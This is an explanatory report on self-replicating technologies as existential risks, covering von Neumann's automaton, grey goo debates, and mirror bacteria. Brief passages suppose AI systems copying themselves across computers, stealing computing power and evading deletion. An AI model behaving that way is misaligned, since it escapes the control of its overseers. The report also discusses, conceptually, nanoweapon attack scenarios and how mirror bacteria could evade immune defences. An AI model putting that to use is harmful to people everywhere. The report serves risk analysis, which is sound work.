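# Self-replicating technologies as an existential risk, and how powerful a replicator would have to be

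## What a replicator is, and the argument that it threatens survival

A self-replicating technology is one that can make copies of itself. The candidates include machines too small to see, engineered organisms, AI systems that start their own copies on other computers, and factories that build more factories. A population that keeps doubling soon becomes enormous, so some researchers fear that one of these technologies, released by accident or on purpose, could end humanity. Others doubt that a replicator would spread far before people stopped it, or that copying has much to do with the danger. Much of the disagreement is about what a replicator would have to be able to do, besides copying itself, to threaten everyone.

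A replicator is anything that, like a bacterium, makes working copies of itself that can make further copies. A printing press is not a replicator because it prints only pages, and neither is a machine whose copies cannot copy themselves.

The other term to define is "existential risk". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent collapse or a permanent dystopia. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the extinction has to be premature, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway. Bostrom's definition leaves it unclear whether it would be an existential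 catastrophe if machines replaced people and ran a flourishing civilisation, since the machines would themselves be intelligent life from Earth. In this report, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects, and a world of thriving machines with no people counts as extinction.

A replicator that killed a billion people would cause the worst disaster in history, but it would not cause an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

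### From Butler's letter to von Neumann's machine

*Rise of the Self-Replicators*, by Taylor and Dorin, traces speculation about machines that breed back to the mid-1600s. The best-known early example is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the newspaper *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863.

Butler expected machines to succeed humanity as the dominant form of life and to keep people as people now keep horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated. He did not expect human extinction, because machines could not reproduce by themselves. People built, fuelled and repaired them, so if humanity died out the machines would be "as badly off or even worse". This dependence remains the main reason to think people are safe from their machines. Butler allowed that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs, since people had every interest in supplying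 them, and he ended by urging readers to destroy every machine at once. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. On Ord's definition, though, permanent and inescapable domestication could well count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out what the reproductive organs would have to do. He described the design in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. His editor, Arthur Burks, pieced the lectures together from a poor typescript and listeners' notes and published them posthumously in von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

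It was puzzling how a machine could reproduce, as living things do, without each generation being simpler than the last. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product plus rules for assembling it. A machine that contains a full description of itself also seems to need a description of that description, and so on.

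Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among loose parts. It has three working units and a stored description, a chain of rigid pieces that encodes building instructions in binary.

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts floating nearby.
- The copier, B, duplicates the chain piece by piece without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in turn. It has B duplicate the chain, has A build whatever the chain describes, then ties a spare chain to the new machine and cuts both loose.

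If the chain describes A, B and C, the offspring is another A, B and C with its own description attached, and it can start again. This avoids the endless regress because the chain does not have to describe itself. The machine uses it once as instructions and once as text to copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that molecular biologists later found the same double use in living cells. Ribosomes and their supporting machinery build proteins from the genetic instructions, while enzymes called DNA polymerases copy the DNA without interpreting it.

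Burks noticed that the copier in the lecture version makes too few chains for the number of working replicators to grow. It turns one chain into two. The constructor uses up one of them as it reads, and the offspring leaves with the other, so the parent has no description left and can't build anything more. The copier must make three chains for the cycle to end with two machines that can both reproduce.

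Von Neumann also believed that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts could only make things simpler than themselves. Above that minimum, the process could become "explosive", by which he meant that each machine could produce others more complex than itself, not that the number of copies would run away. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate. To exclude growing crystals, he added a stricter test than the definition above, requiring that a true self-reproducer also be able to pass on changes. In his design, random changes to the chain are passed on. Most of them leave the next generation sterile, but a few alter only some extra device that the machine builds alongside its copies, and those changes persist.

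### Finding inputs and being handed them

Von Neumann assumed that his machine had a practically unlimited supply of finished parts, and he put off the question of fuel and energy. He acknowledged that by taking the parts as given he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. In the chapter *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin add that the machine had no way to maintain itself and would have been very easy to damage.

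Engineers have stayed close to the free-parts version. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, reviewed earlier self-copying robots and found that they assembled their copies from prefabricated pieces. They propose a more ambitious design, a small spacecraft that would gather material from asteroids or other bodies and print new components from it. They estimate that it could reproduce about 70 percent of its own mass, but its microchips would have to come from Earth.

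That missing 30 percent limits how far the probe can spread. A probe that sets out with chips for twenty copies can make only twenty, and whoever controls the chips controls the population. Self-copying factories face the same gap on a larger scale. Still, no replicator makes everything from scratch. A bacterium takes in sugar that something else produced, and an AI system that copies itself takes over entire computers. How far a replicator can spread depends on whether its surroundings already hold the inputs it needs, in places where nobody can lock them up. A program that runs on ordinary computers would be surrounded by the parts it needs, so its environment would be much closer to von Neumann's container than an asteroid is.

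### How fast copies multiply, and what stops them

When the inputs are at hand and nothing removes the copies, their number follows a simple rule. If there are N₀ copies at the start and the population takes a time T to double, then after a time t the number is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the doubling time T is three days, one copy becomes two after three days and 1,024 after thirty. Reaching ten million copies takes a little over 23 doublings, or about 70 days.

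Halfway through, on day 35, there are only about 3,200 copies, few enough to overlook. Starting with a thousand copies instead of one brings the ten-million mark forward by only 30 days, while halving the doubling time halves the wait.

The formula leaves out removal, which the reproduction number, R, takes into account. R is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before something removes it or it stops working. The population grows if R is above 1 and dwindles if R is below 1, however quickly each copy works. Von Neumann's two-chain machine has an R of exactly 1, so its numbers would never rise.

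R and the doubling time are easy to confuse, and the example helps to separate them. A population that doubles every three days grows by 26 percent a day. Defenders who destroy about 21 percent of the copies each day cancel that growth, which puts R at 1. If they destroy only 10 percent, the population grows by about 13 percent a day, doubles every five and a half days, and reaches ten million after roughly 128 days instead of 70. A partial defence only delays growth, and the number of copies that defenders must destroy each day to stop it rises from about 21 when there are a hundred copies to more than two million when there are ten million.

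Any replicator also stops growing eventually, even if nothing fights it, because it runs out of something it needs. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) describes how *E. coli* bacteria usually grow in a flask of nutrient liquid: they pause while they adapt, grow exponentially, then level off once they have eaten the food. Doubling the supply of whatever runs out first allows only one more doubling of the population.

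How large a population of replicators can grow therefore depends on which input is scarcest. Bostrom suggested that engineers could make microscopic machines depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild, so that the population could never outgrow the stock of that chemical. If the limiting input is plant matter or sunlight, the population could grow large enough to be a concern for everyone.

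### Five conditions

The claim that a replicator could end humanity needs all of the following to hold.

1. The replicator copies itself unaided.
2. It can obtain enough resources to go on copying.
3. It spreads faster than people, or anything else, can remove it.
4. Its spread kills people or takes what they need to live.
5. No refuge or chance of recovery remains.

Unaided copying is on the list because people usually stop helping something once they know it is killing them. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue from this observation that a process that does great harm must either need very little human help or get around people's habit of avoiding what hurts them. People used asbestos widely, for example, before they learned that it harmed their health, and a replicator that people gladly copied because it was useful could spread widely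 before the damage showed. Condition 1 is therefore slightly stricter than necessary, though a replicator that harms its helpers must eventually manage without them.

Conditions 2 and 3 restate the growth requirements that the ceiling be high enough and that R stay above 1 against real opposition. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the word "cascading" for harms that build up through many moderate steps, with epidemics as the standard example. They think such harms usually leave more opportunities to respond than an asteroid strike does. Those opportunities disappear if the harm spreads very fast, stays hidden for a long time as a slow-incubating disease does, or damages the communication and trust that a joint response depends on.

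Condition 4 is easy to overlook, but a replicator can spread without doing harm. Soil bacteria copy themselves without help, find food almost everywhere and would survive any attempt to eradicate them, yet people live among them without trouble.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. People live all over the planet, some cut off from outside contact for months at a time and some with several years' food in store. To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe has to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways this might happen: the harm could be everywhere at once, like a poison throughout the atmosphere; people could carry it with them; or some agent could search for the survivors. A catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone directly could still cause extinction by ruining the environment so that the survivors cannot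 feed themselves, or by destroying some capability that they need in the long run. An intelligent replicator could search for survivors, but a mindless one has to be everywhere, travel with its victims or ruin their environment.

Because every condition must hold, the probabilities multiply. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe begins, g the chance that it becomes global given that it has begun, and e the chance that it then kills everyone. Halving any one of the three halves the total. Five conditions multiply in the same way. If each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about a third. Each probability must take the earlier conditions as given because the conditions are not independent. An AI system able to steal computing power (condition 2) is probably also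 good at avoiding deletion (condition 3), so multiplying their separate probabilities would give too low a figure.

How powerful a replicator must be has no fixed answer, because the abilities it needs to meet each condition depend on the defences it faces. Von Neumann made the general point in the 1949 lectures that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without saying what surroundings it works in. The replicator described earlier, which doubles every three days, needs no further ability to keep growing if defenders remove 10 percent of the copies a day. If they remove 30 percent, it has to double in under two days, hide well enough to reduce its losses, or disable the defenders. Faster copying can therefore make up, to a point, for less skill at evading or disabling defenders, and a replicator needs less of both when defences are weak.

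There are roughly four views on how powerful a replicator would have to be to threaten human survival. Some hold that mindless replicators would be enough. Their classic example is grey goo, a swarm of microscopic machines that consume living matter to build more of themselves. Others hold that AI of roughly human ability would be enough once it could copy itself, since a very large number of copies could together do what one could not. A third view is that the danger comes from selection, because copies vary and the variants that spread best become common, even if nobody wanted them. The fourth is that the danger depends on capability rather than copying, since a sufficiently capable system would be deadly without copying itself and a weak one would be harmless however many copies there were. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways the world might end includes cases that fit more than one of these views.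 He ranks the risks roughly by probability and puts deliberate misuse of self-copying microscopic machines first. Fourth is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, which is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. He does not mention copying when he describes that case.

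## The view that mindless machines would be enough: grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that machines with no intelligence could destroy the living world. The book popularized molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build objects by putting molecules exactly where a design calls for them. The basic tool would be the assembler, a device with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. It would follow instructions on a tape and add atoms to a structure, one or a few at a time.

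An assembler with the right tape could build another assembler. It would follow the tape as instructions and also copy it for the new machine, as von Neumann's machine does with its chain. Freitas and Merkle reprint Drexler's estimate that an assembler with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, though he allowed for a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. One replicator in a bottle of suitable chemicals would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and within a day the copies would weigh a ton.

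Drexler worried about replicators that could survive outdoors and feed on whatever they found there. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and leave nothing edible. Tough artificial bacteria that could digest anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This could happen without anyone intending it or the machines planning it, if the machines out-competed natural organisms as invasive species sometimes do. Nanotechnology enthusiasts called the scenario grey goo, though the replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler took the name to mean that replicators could out-compete all other life and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

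### Joy's warning

The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics and argued that all three differ from nuclear weapons in two ways.

One difference is that a bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". In 25 years of work on computer networks, Joy had seen runaway copying, which at worst disabled a machine or network. The new technologies would copy themselves in the physical world. The other difference is that a state needed scarce materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear weapon, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge. Small groups could then cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".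 He added that companies were developing these technologies openly and for profit, so governments could not confine the work to a few national laboratories.

The argument about access is weaker for nanotechnology than for genetic engineering. Someone who engineers a microbe starts with a cell that already copies itself, while someone who wants grey goo has to build the first replicator. A published recipe is no help without a machine able to carry it out, so knowledge would be enough only once molecular fabricators were common. Joy thought the enabling breakthrough was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not come by 2020.

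He also thought a simple laboratory accident could release grey goo. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who published the first quantitative study of the danger that same spring, disagreed. He thought a machine able to consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to design and was highly unlikely to appear by accident.

### From one speck to the whole biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) called the scenario "ecophagy", the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators. He asked how fast it could happen if the machines worked as well as physics seemed to allow.

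He first estimated how much carbon the replicators could consume. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, which is roughly 23 percent of their weight, so all life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Replicators built mostly from diamond-like carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg before the carbon ran out.

Freitas then estimated the size of the smallest possible replicator. Two of Drexler's arms, at four million atoms each, plus a simple computer and the other necessary parts, come to about 70 million atoms. Their total mass would be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, close to that of the smallest cells that biologists think could live independently. He found it hard to imagine anything much simpler that could digest every kind of living matter.

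An arm that places a million atoms a second needs about 100 seconds to assemble a machine of this size. Faster arms might cut the time to one second, but they would run much hotter and make more mistakes, and Freitas judged that speed probably unachievable.

The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first replicator, so reaching it takes about 109 doublings. At 100 seconds each, they take 10,900 seconds, or about three hours. Freitas's figure is 7,600 seconds, because he assumed that every finished part of a half-built copy starts work at once. Growth is then continuous, and the population multiplies by 2.718 every 100 seconds instead of doubling. He rounded his figure to 10,000 seconds.

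Errors in the masses hardly affect this result. Starting with a kilogram of replicators would skip 59 doublings and save about an hour and 40 minutes. The copying time matters far more. At Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds per copy, the 109 doublings take 30 hours.

Three hours is also far too short for replicators that start in one place. Tiny machines drifting at average wind speed, about ten metres a second, need roughly a month to get round the world. To cut that to 40 minutes, someone would have to release them at a million evenly spaced sites. The three-hour figure therefore applies to an attack in which someone has already spread replicators around the world. An escape from a single laboratory would take weeks at least.

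Shortages of particular elements could also slow the machines. The nanomachine designs of the time used much more sulphur than living things contain, and gathering enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times longer. That would extend the three hours to about five days, although Freitas expected that better choices of material could reduce such delays.

### Speed against waste heat

Freitas found a tighter limit in the heat the replicators would give off. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product with ordinary chemistry would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. Enough replicators working at once would heat their surroundings until their food charred or the water boiled away.

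Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it to space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. From this Freitas worked out the shortest time in which the last doubling could happen without pushing the average surface temperature above a chosen limit T:

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here t is in seconds, T is in kelvins and E is the heat released during the last doubling, in joules. The first term in the brackets is the power Earth radiates at temperature T, and the second is the power it absorbs from the Sun. The difference is the power the replicators can release. It is zero at 281 K (8°C), which is the normal temperature in this simplified model because Freitas left out the greenhouse effect.

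| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 320 K (47°C) | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The top row is the source of Freitas's best-known conclusion, that replicators which warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish. He thought 4°C was close to the point at which climatologists would notice the warming immediately. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to detect. Much slower ones would have to contend with plant regrowth. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year to outpace it.

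The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling. Once the population reaches the heat limit, its total output can't rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and by Freitas's rule the whole heat-limited phase lasts about 40 months. But his energy estimate looks too large. The times in the table imply 5 × 10²³ joules for the last doubling alone. That is 100 MJ for every kilogram of life on Earth, although he estimates that only 23 percent of that mass can become replicators. Building 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators would release about 1.2 × 10²³ joules in all, close to what Freitas calculated for burning the entire biosphere. At 4°C of warming, the whole process would take about five months.

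The right-hand column shows how much depends on the chemistry. Drexler thought that nearly reversible processes might cut waste heat to 0.1 MJ per kilogram, in which case heat would barely slow the replicators. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. He also doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than natural enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve.

### Whether the heat would come too late

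Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. Within weeks, two readers on internet mailing lists argued that he was too confident.

The programmer Hal Finney (2000) replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He imagined attackers who spread billions or trillions of dormant seeds as dust over many months, after which the seeds all start copying themselves at once. The warming would be the same everywhere, so no local hot spot would stand out. Finney calculated that the replicators' heat output at the boiling point of water is only about 70 times their output at the 4°C alarm, so they would go from one to the other in six or seven doublings, or about 11 minutes.

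The calculation holds up well. Finney rounded one figure generously, and with less rounding the ratio is about 40, so the warning time falls to nine minutes. A more serious worry is that he used the temperature Earth would eventually reach, although a planet takes time to heat up. But Freitas argued that most of the heat would stay in the replicators and the living matter they were consuming. If so, the temperature rise is proportional to the mass of replicators built so far. Boiling is 92 degrees above normal in this model, so going from 4 degrees of warming to boiling takes 23 times as many replicators, which is still fewer than five doublings. The seeds would also be very hard to find beforehand. A trillion of Freitas's smallest replicators, without a protective coating, would weigh about two milligrams in total, and there would be one for every 500 square metres of Earth's surface.

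Finney's scenario requires more of the machines. They have to survive months of weather and then activate at the same time, so they would need a shell and a clock added to a device that Freitas had already made as small as he could. The scenario also depends on the 100-second copying time. Five doublings take nearly an hour and a half at Drexler's slower speed, and five days if each copy takes a day.

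In a message about the same paper, Peter McCluskey (2000) questioned whether the replicators would need to release so much heat. They could turn a tenth of the surrounding living matter into new replicators and cut up and store the rest. People would regard this as total destruction, but most of the heat would be released later or never. He estimated that destruction could then spread ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit allows. This is correct for the 20-month figure, which would fall to about two months. Compared with the corrected figure of five months, destruction would be only a little over twice as fast, because Freitas's replicators could never have used more than 23 percent of the mass.

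Replicators designed to kill would need to build even less. Freitas considered an attack in which the machines first multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. He estimated that replicators amounting to 0.06 percent of a person's body weight could kill that person in one second. Building enough to kill eight billion people this way would release less heat than Earth receives from the Sun in a quarter of a second, too little for satellites to detect. He proposed defending people with about a hundred billion microscopic monitors in each body, which would inspect every cell once a day.

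Freitas also described a "gray dust" that would build itself from carbon dioxide and sunlight while floating in the air. Ignoring the time the dust takes to spread, one such machine could multiply into enough dust to block the Sun in two days, with about three and a half hours of warning between a detectable one percent dimming and darkness. He suggested responding with a fleet of tiny robots carrying nets, which would need 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. That is longer than the warning, but the dust depends on sunlight, so its growth would stop accelerating once it blocked the light. The defenders could then catch up, and a few days of darkness would not cause extinction.

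McCluskey's other complaint was that Freitas treated detection as the hard part. People detect wildfires and epidemics early and still fail to stop them. Freitas did give reasons to expect the defenders to win: they can stockpile machines in advance, their machines don't have to copy themselves, and a complex device is usually easier to wreck than to build. These are real advantages, but only for defenders who already have nanotechnology as good as the attackers'. Finney thought that a system able to inspect every cell on the planet would be among the most advanced applications of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone finished building it. Joy distrusted such shields because a defence that powerful might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect.

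Heat would therefore give good warning of replicators that escaped from one place and consumed everything in their path, but little or no warning of a designed weapon. Both conclusions assume that somebody can build the machine.

### Smalley's objections

The best-known sceptic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he argued that Drexler's assembler could not work.

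Smalley pointed out that when two atoms bond in a chemical reaction, perhaps five to fifteen atoms around the site shift at the same time. To control the reaction, an assembler would need a manipulator for each of them, and since manipulators are also made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also described a problem of sticky fingers, which is that an atom that bonds to the manipulator may not come off.

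Drexler replied that he had never proposed to grip atoms individually. His machines would bring reactive molecules together at the right place and angle, and the molecules would then react by ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes already make precise products without gripping single atoms. The argument continued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work in water, where chemistry can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because conveyors and positioning arms would move the molecules. Smalley compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love, and said that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as one wishes.

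Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was criticizing a machine that nobody had proposed. Experiments also support the basic idea. In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope, a probe that scans surfaces, to pull single silicon atoms out of a crystal and put others back by mechanical contact alone. But this was only one reaction on one very clean surface, so Smalley's question about how many kinds of reaction could work this way remained open. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such manufacturing.

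Water is a harder problem for grey goo than for a factory. A factory could operate in a dry vacuum on purified chemicals. Grey goo would have to take in wood, soil bacteria and flesh, which are wet and chemically varied, break them down, and deliver clean parts to a dry interior. The equipment for all of this would have to fit inside the replicator, and Freitas's smallest is about 120 nanometres across.

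According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants at a workshop it held with the Royal Academy of Engineering thought self-replicating nanorobots were "likely to be physically impossible". In their full report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), the two academies said more cautiously that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream science or industry in developing them. This position is easier to defend, because a bacterium is a self-replicating machine with microscopic parts, so physics clearly allows such machines in general. The doubt is about a much tougher, dry-built kind that can consume anything.

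### Factories that stay where they are

By then Drexler had stopped regarding runaway replicators as the main danger. He had already described a desktop factory in 1992. Freitas and Merkle explain that it would take in a solution of small organic molecules and pass them through ten stages of progressively larger machines, producing about a kilogram of finished goods an hour. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) worked out a more detailed version with many small fabricators fixed in place.

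Phoenix's factory could build a second factory, so it counts as a replicator under the definition used here. But it can copy itself only while people supply the chemicals, power and instructions, and a fabricator removed from it would do nothing. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that such factories would make everything people had wanted from free-living assemblers, and that the factories would not need to be able to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler concluded that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator requires. But *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the Institute of Physics press release about *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, quotes him as saying that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, even though the tools of the time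 could not build them.

This rules out most of the ways grey goo could start by accident. If useful factories can't function outdoors, a fault won't turn one into something that can.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, agreed that the safe designs were possible but pointed out that they do not stop anyone from deliberately building dangerous ones. He quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research. The Center saw almost no military or commercial value in grey goo and only limited value to terrorists, but thought that blackmailers or reckless hobbyists might want it. People already write computer viruses for similar reasons. Phoenix and Drexler expected other nanotechnology weapons to be easier to build and more likely to attract funding. That makes grey goo an odd choice for a state, though a group that wanted to kill everyone might not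 care about those advantages.

Joy wanted to give up the dangerous research altogether, as the United States had given up biological weapons before the international ban of 1972. That precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, since the Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Freitas thought a general ban on the research would fail in the same way and would mainly hold back the people building defences. He preferred to ban only replicators that can forage for themselves. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

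### Molecular manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler. Researchers can place single atoms with microscope probes, and the work is still advancing. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how specially made molecules fixed to a silicon surface can repeatedly pull single hydrogen atoms off a probe. Drexler had this kind of mechanically guided reaction in mind, but it is only one of the many different steps needed to build an assembler. Freitas's smallest replicator contains 70 million atoms. A probe that placed one atom every second, without stopping or making a mistake, would need more than two years to build it.

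Work with DNA has come closer to self-copying. *Toward Three-Dimensional DNA Industrial Nanorobots* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes tiny devices made of folded DNA that position other pieces of DNA and join them into copies of themselves. The experimenters supply the prepared strands and drive each round by changing the temperature and shining ultraviolet light, so the copying stops without them. Like von Neumann's machine among its floating parts, these devices are given nearly everything they need.

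According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's account of grey goo, which Freitas quotes, one very small package would have to contain the ability to travel, a shell that protects it from chemicals and ultraviolet light, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a metabolism that can break down whatever it meets, and the means to build all of this again. None of this requires intelligence. The replicator would not have to search for survivors either, because it would destroy the plants and animals they depend on. Only the digestion and construction require chemistry that nobody has demonstrated, but the whole case for grey goo depends on them.

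Bacteria already do all five things, though each species can live on only some kinds of food. Billions of years of evolution have not produced one that eats everything, perhaps because such an organism is impossible, or perhaps only because evolution had no path to it. But a mindless replicator might not need Drexler's chemistry if it started as a living cell and escaped whatever normally keeps bacteria in check. This is the worry about mirror bacteria.

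## Mirror bacteria: a mindless replicator that biologists take seriously

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call such molecules chiral. The two forms can interact differently with another chiral molecule. For example, one form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are also chiral and fit the two forms differently.

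All known life uses right-handed sugars in DNA and RNA and left-handed amino acids in proteins, and nobody knows why. In *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026) see no sign that these forms work better than their mirror images. Mirror DNA would store information equally well, though its helix would turn the other way, and mirror enzymes would carry out the same reactions on mirror ingredients.

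A mirror bacterium would be a bacterium with every chiral molecule reversed. It would grow just as its ordinary counterpart does if it were alone in a flask with suitable food. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's chiral molecules at once. The first one would therefore have to be made in a laboratory.

Some biologists used to see making a mirror bacterium as a worthy long-term goal. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues made the case against it in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, which *Science* published under a slightly shorter title in December 2024. The 38 signatories said that most of them were initially sceptical of the danger, and that some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had a large grant to do so, and according to the GGR Newsletter she stopped the work and chose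 not to renew the grant. Scientists seldom argue for closing their own line of research, so the warning deserves some weight for that reason alone. An accompanying 299-page technical report gives the detailed argument.

### Slow to grow and hard to kill

Most of the food around a mirror bacterium in the wild would have the wrong handedness, but the bacterium would not starve, because some nutrients have no handedness. Nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur are available as simple ions, so the difficulty is finding usable carbon. Cooper and Sweere point out that ordinary *E. coli* can live on any of several carbon compounds that are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol, and can keep growing on as little as 20 micrograms of a suitable one per litre of water. Soil, fresh water and body tissues contain enough. The population would probably also evolve to use more kinds of food. Still,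 Cooper and Sweere expect a mirror bacterium to grow more slowly than its natural rivals.

A mirror bacterium would have an advantage because little could kill it. Viruses called phages are the most common cause of death among bacteria. A phage injects its genes into a cell, which then reads them and builds more phages, but a mirror cell could not read them. Amoebas and other single-celled grazers might swallow a mirror bacterium but could not digest it properly. Most of the antibiotics that microbes use against each other would probably fail too, because they have to fit a target of the usual shape.

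A population grows only if R is above 1, and R depends on deaths as much as on births. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary bacterium in a pond divides once a day and that phages and grazers destroy half the population each day, so its numbers stay level. The mirror version divides only once in ten days but loses just 5 percent of its population each day, to cold, drying and hunger. Its population doubles about every 38 days and is some 700 times larger after a year. A slow-growing organism could therefore take over a habitat even if a faster-dividing one does not spread there.

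There is some evidence that the environment breaks down mirror material slowly. Cooper and Sweere cite an experiment in which researchers put short pieces of mirror and ordinary DNA into pond water. They could still read the mirror DNA a year later, while the ordinary DNA lasted a day. This shows only that enzymes would not break down a mirror cell, which could still die in other ways.

### Infection without an immune response

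The immune system identifies bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. Receptors on certain cells recognise molecules that are common to many microbes and signal an infection. Other cells then engulf the bacteria, cut their proteins into fragments and display the fragments, which prompts the body to make antibodies. Almost all of these steps depend on chiral molecules fitting together. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably trigger antibody production.

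Some immune defences would still work. Immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without recognising them, and the corrosive chemicals they release would damage a mirror cell as much as any other. It is hard to say how much this would help, because the working parts of the immune system could compensate for the failing parts if they operate side by side, but one failure disables everything after it if they operate in sequence. The nearest evidence comes from people born with a single defect in the alarm system or in the display of fragments. These defects kill at least 40 percent of those who have them, even with aggressive treatment, and Cooper and Sweere expect a mirror bacterium to defeat more of the immune system than either defect does.

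The specialised molecules that ordinary germs use to invade tissue would probably fail in mirror form, since they have to fit the host. But bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy people clear them without noticing. A mirror bacterium that got in this way might survive and multiply. If none were killed, a single cell dividing once a day would have about a trillion descendants after 40 days, weighing about a gram. At high enough densities, the bacteria could cause harm by their presence alone, even without a toxin.

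The same reasoning applies to other animals, and probably to plants, although biologists know less about plant and insect immunity. Nick Talbot, a plant scientist who signed the *Science* article, thinks it very likely that a mirror bacterium could infect some plants. He adds in The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* that the effect would be devastating if those plants included major food crops.

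### Why the authors could not rule out extinction

Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not predict human extinction, and they give no probability for this scenario. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there is not enough information for a definitive estimate.

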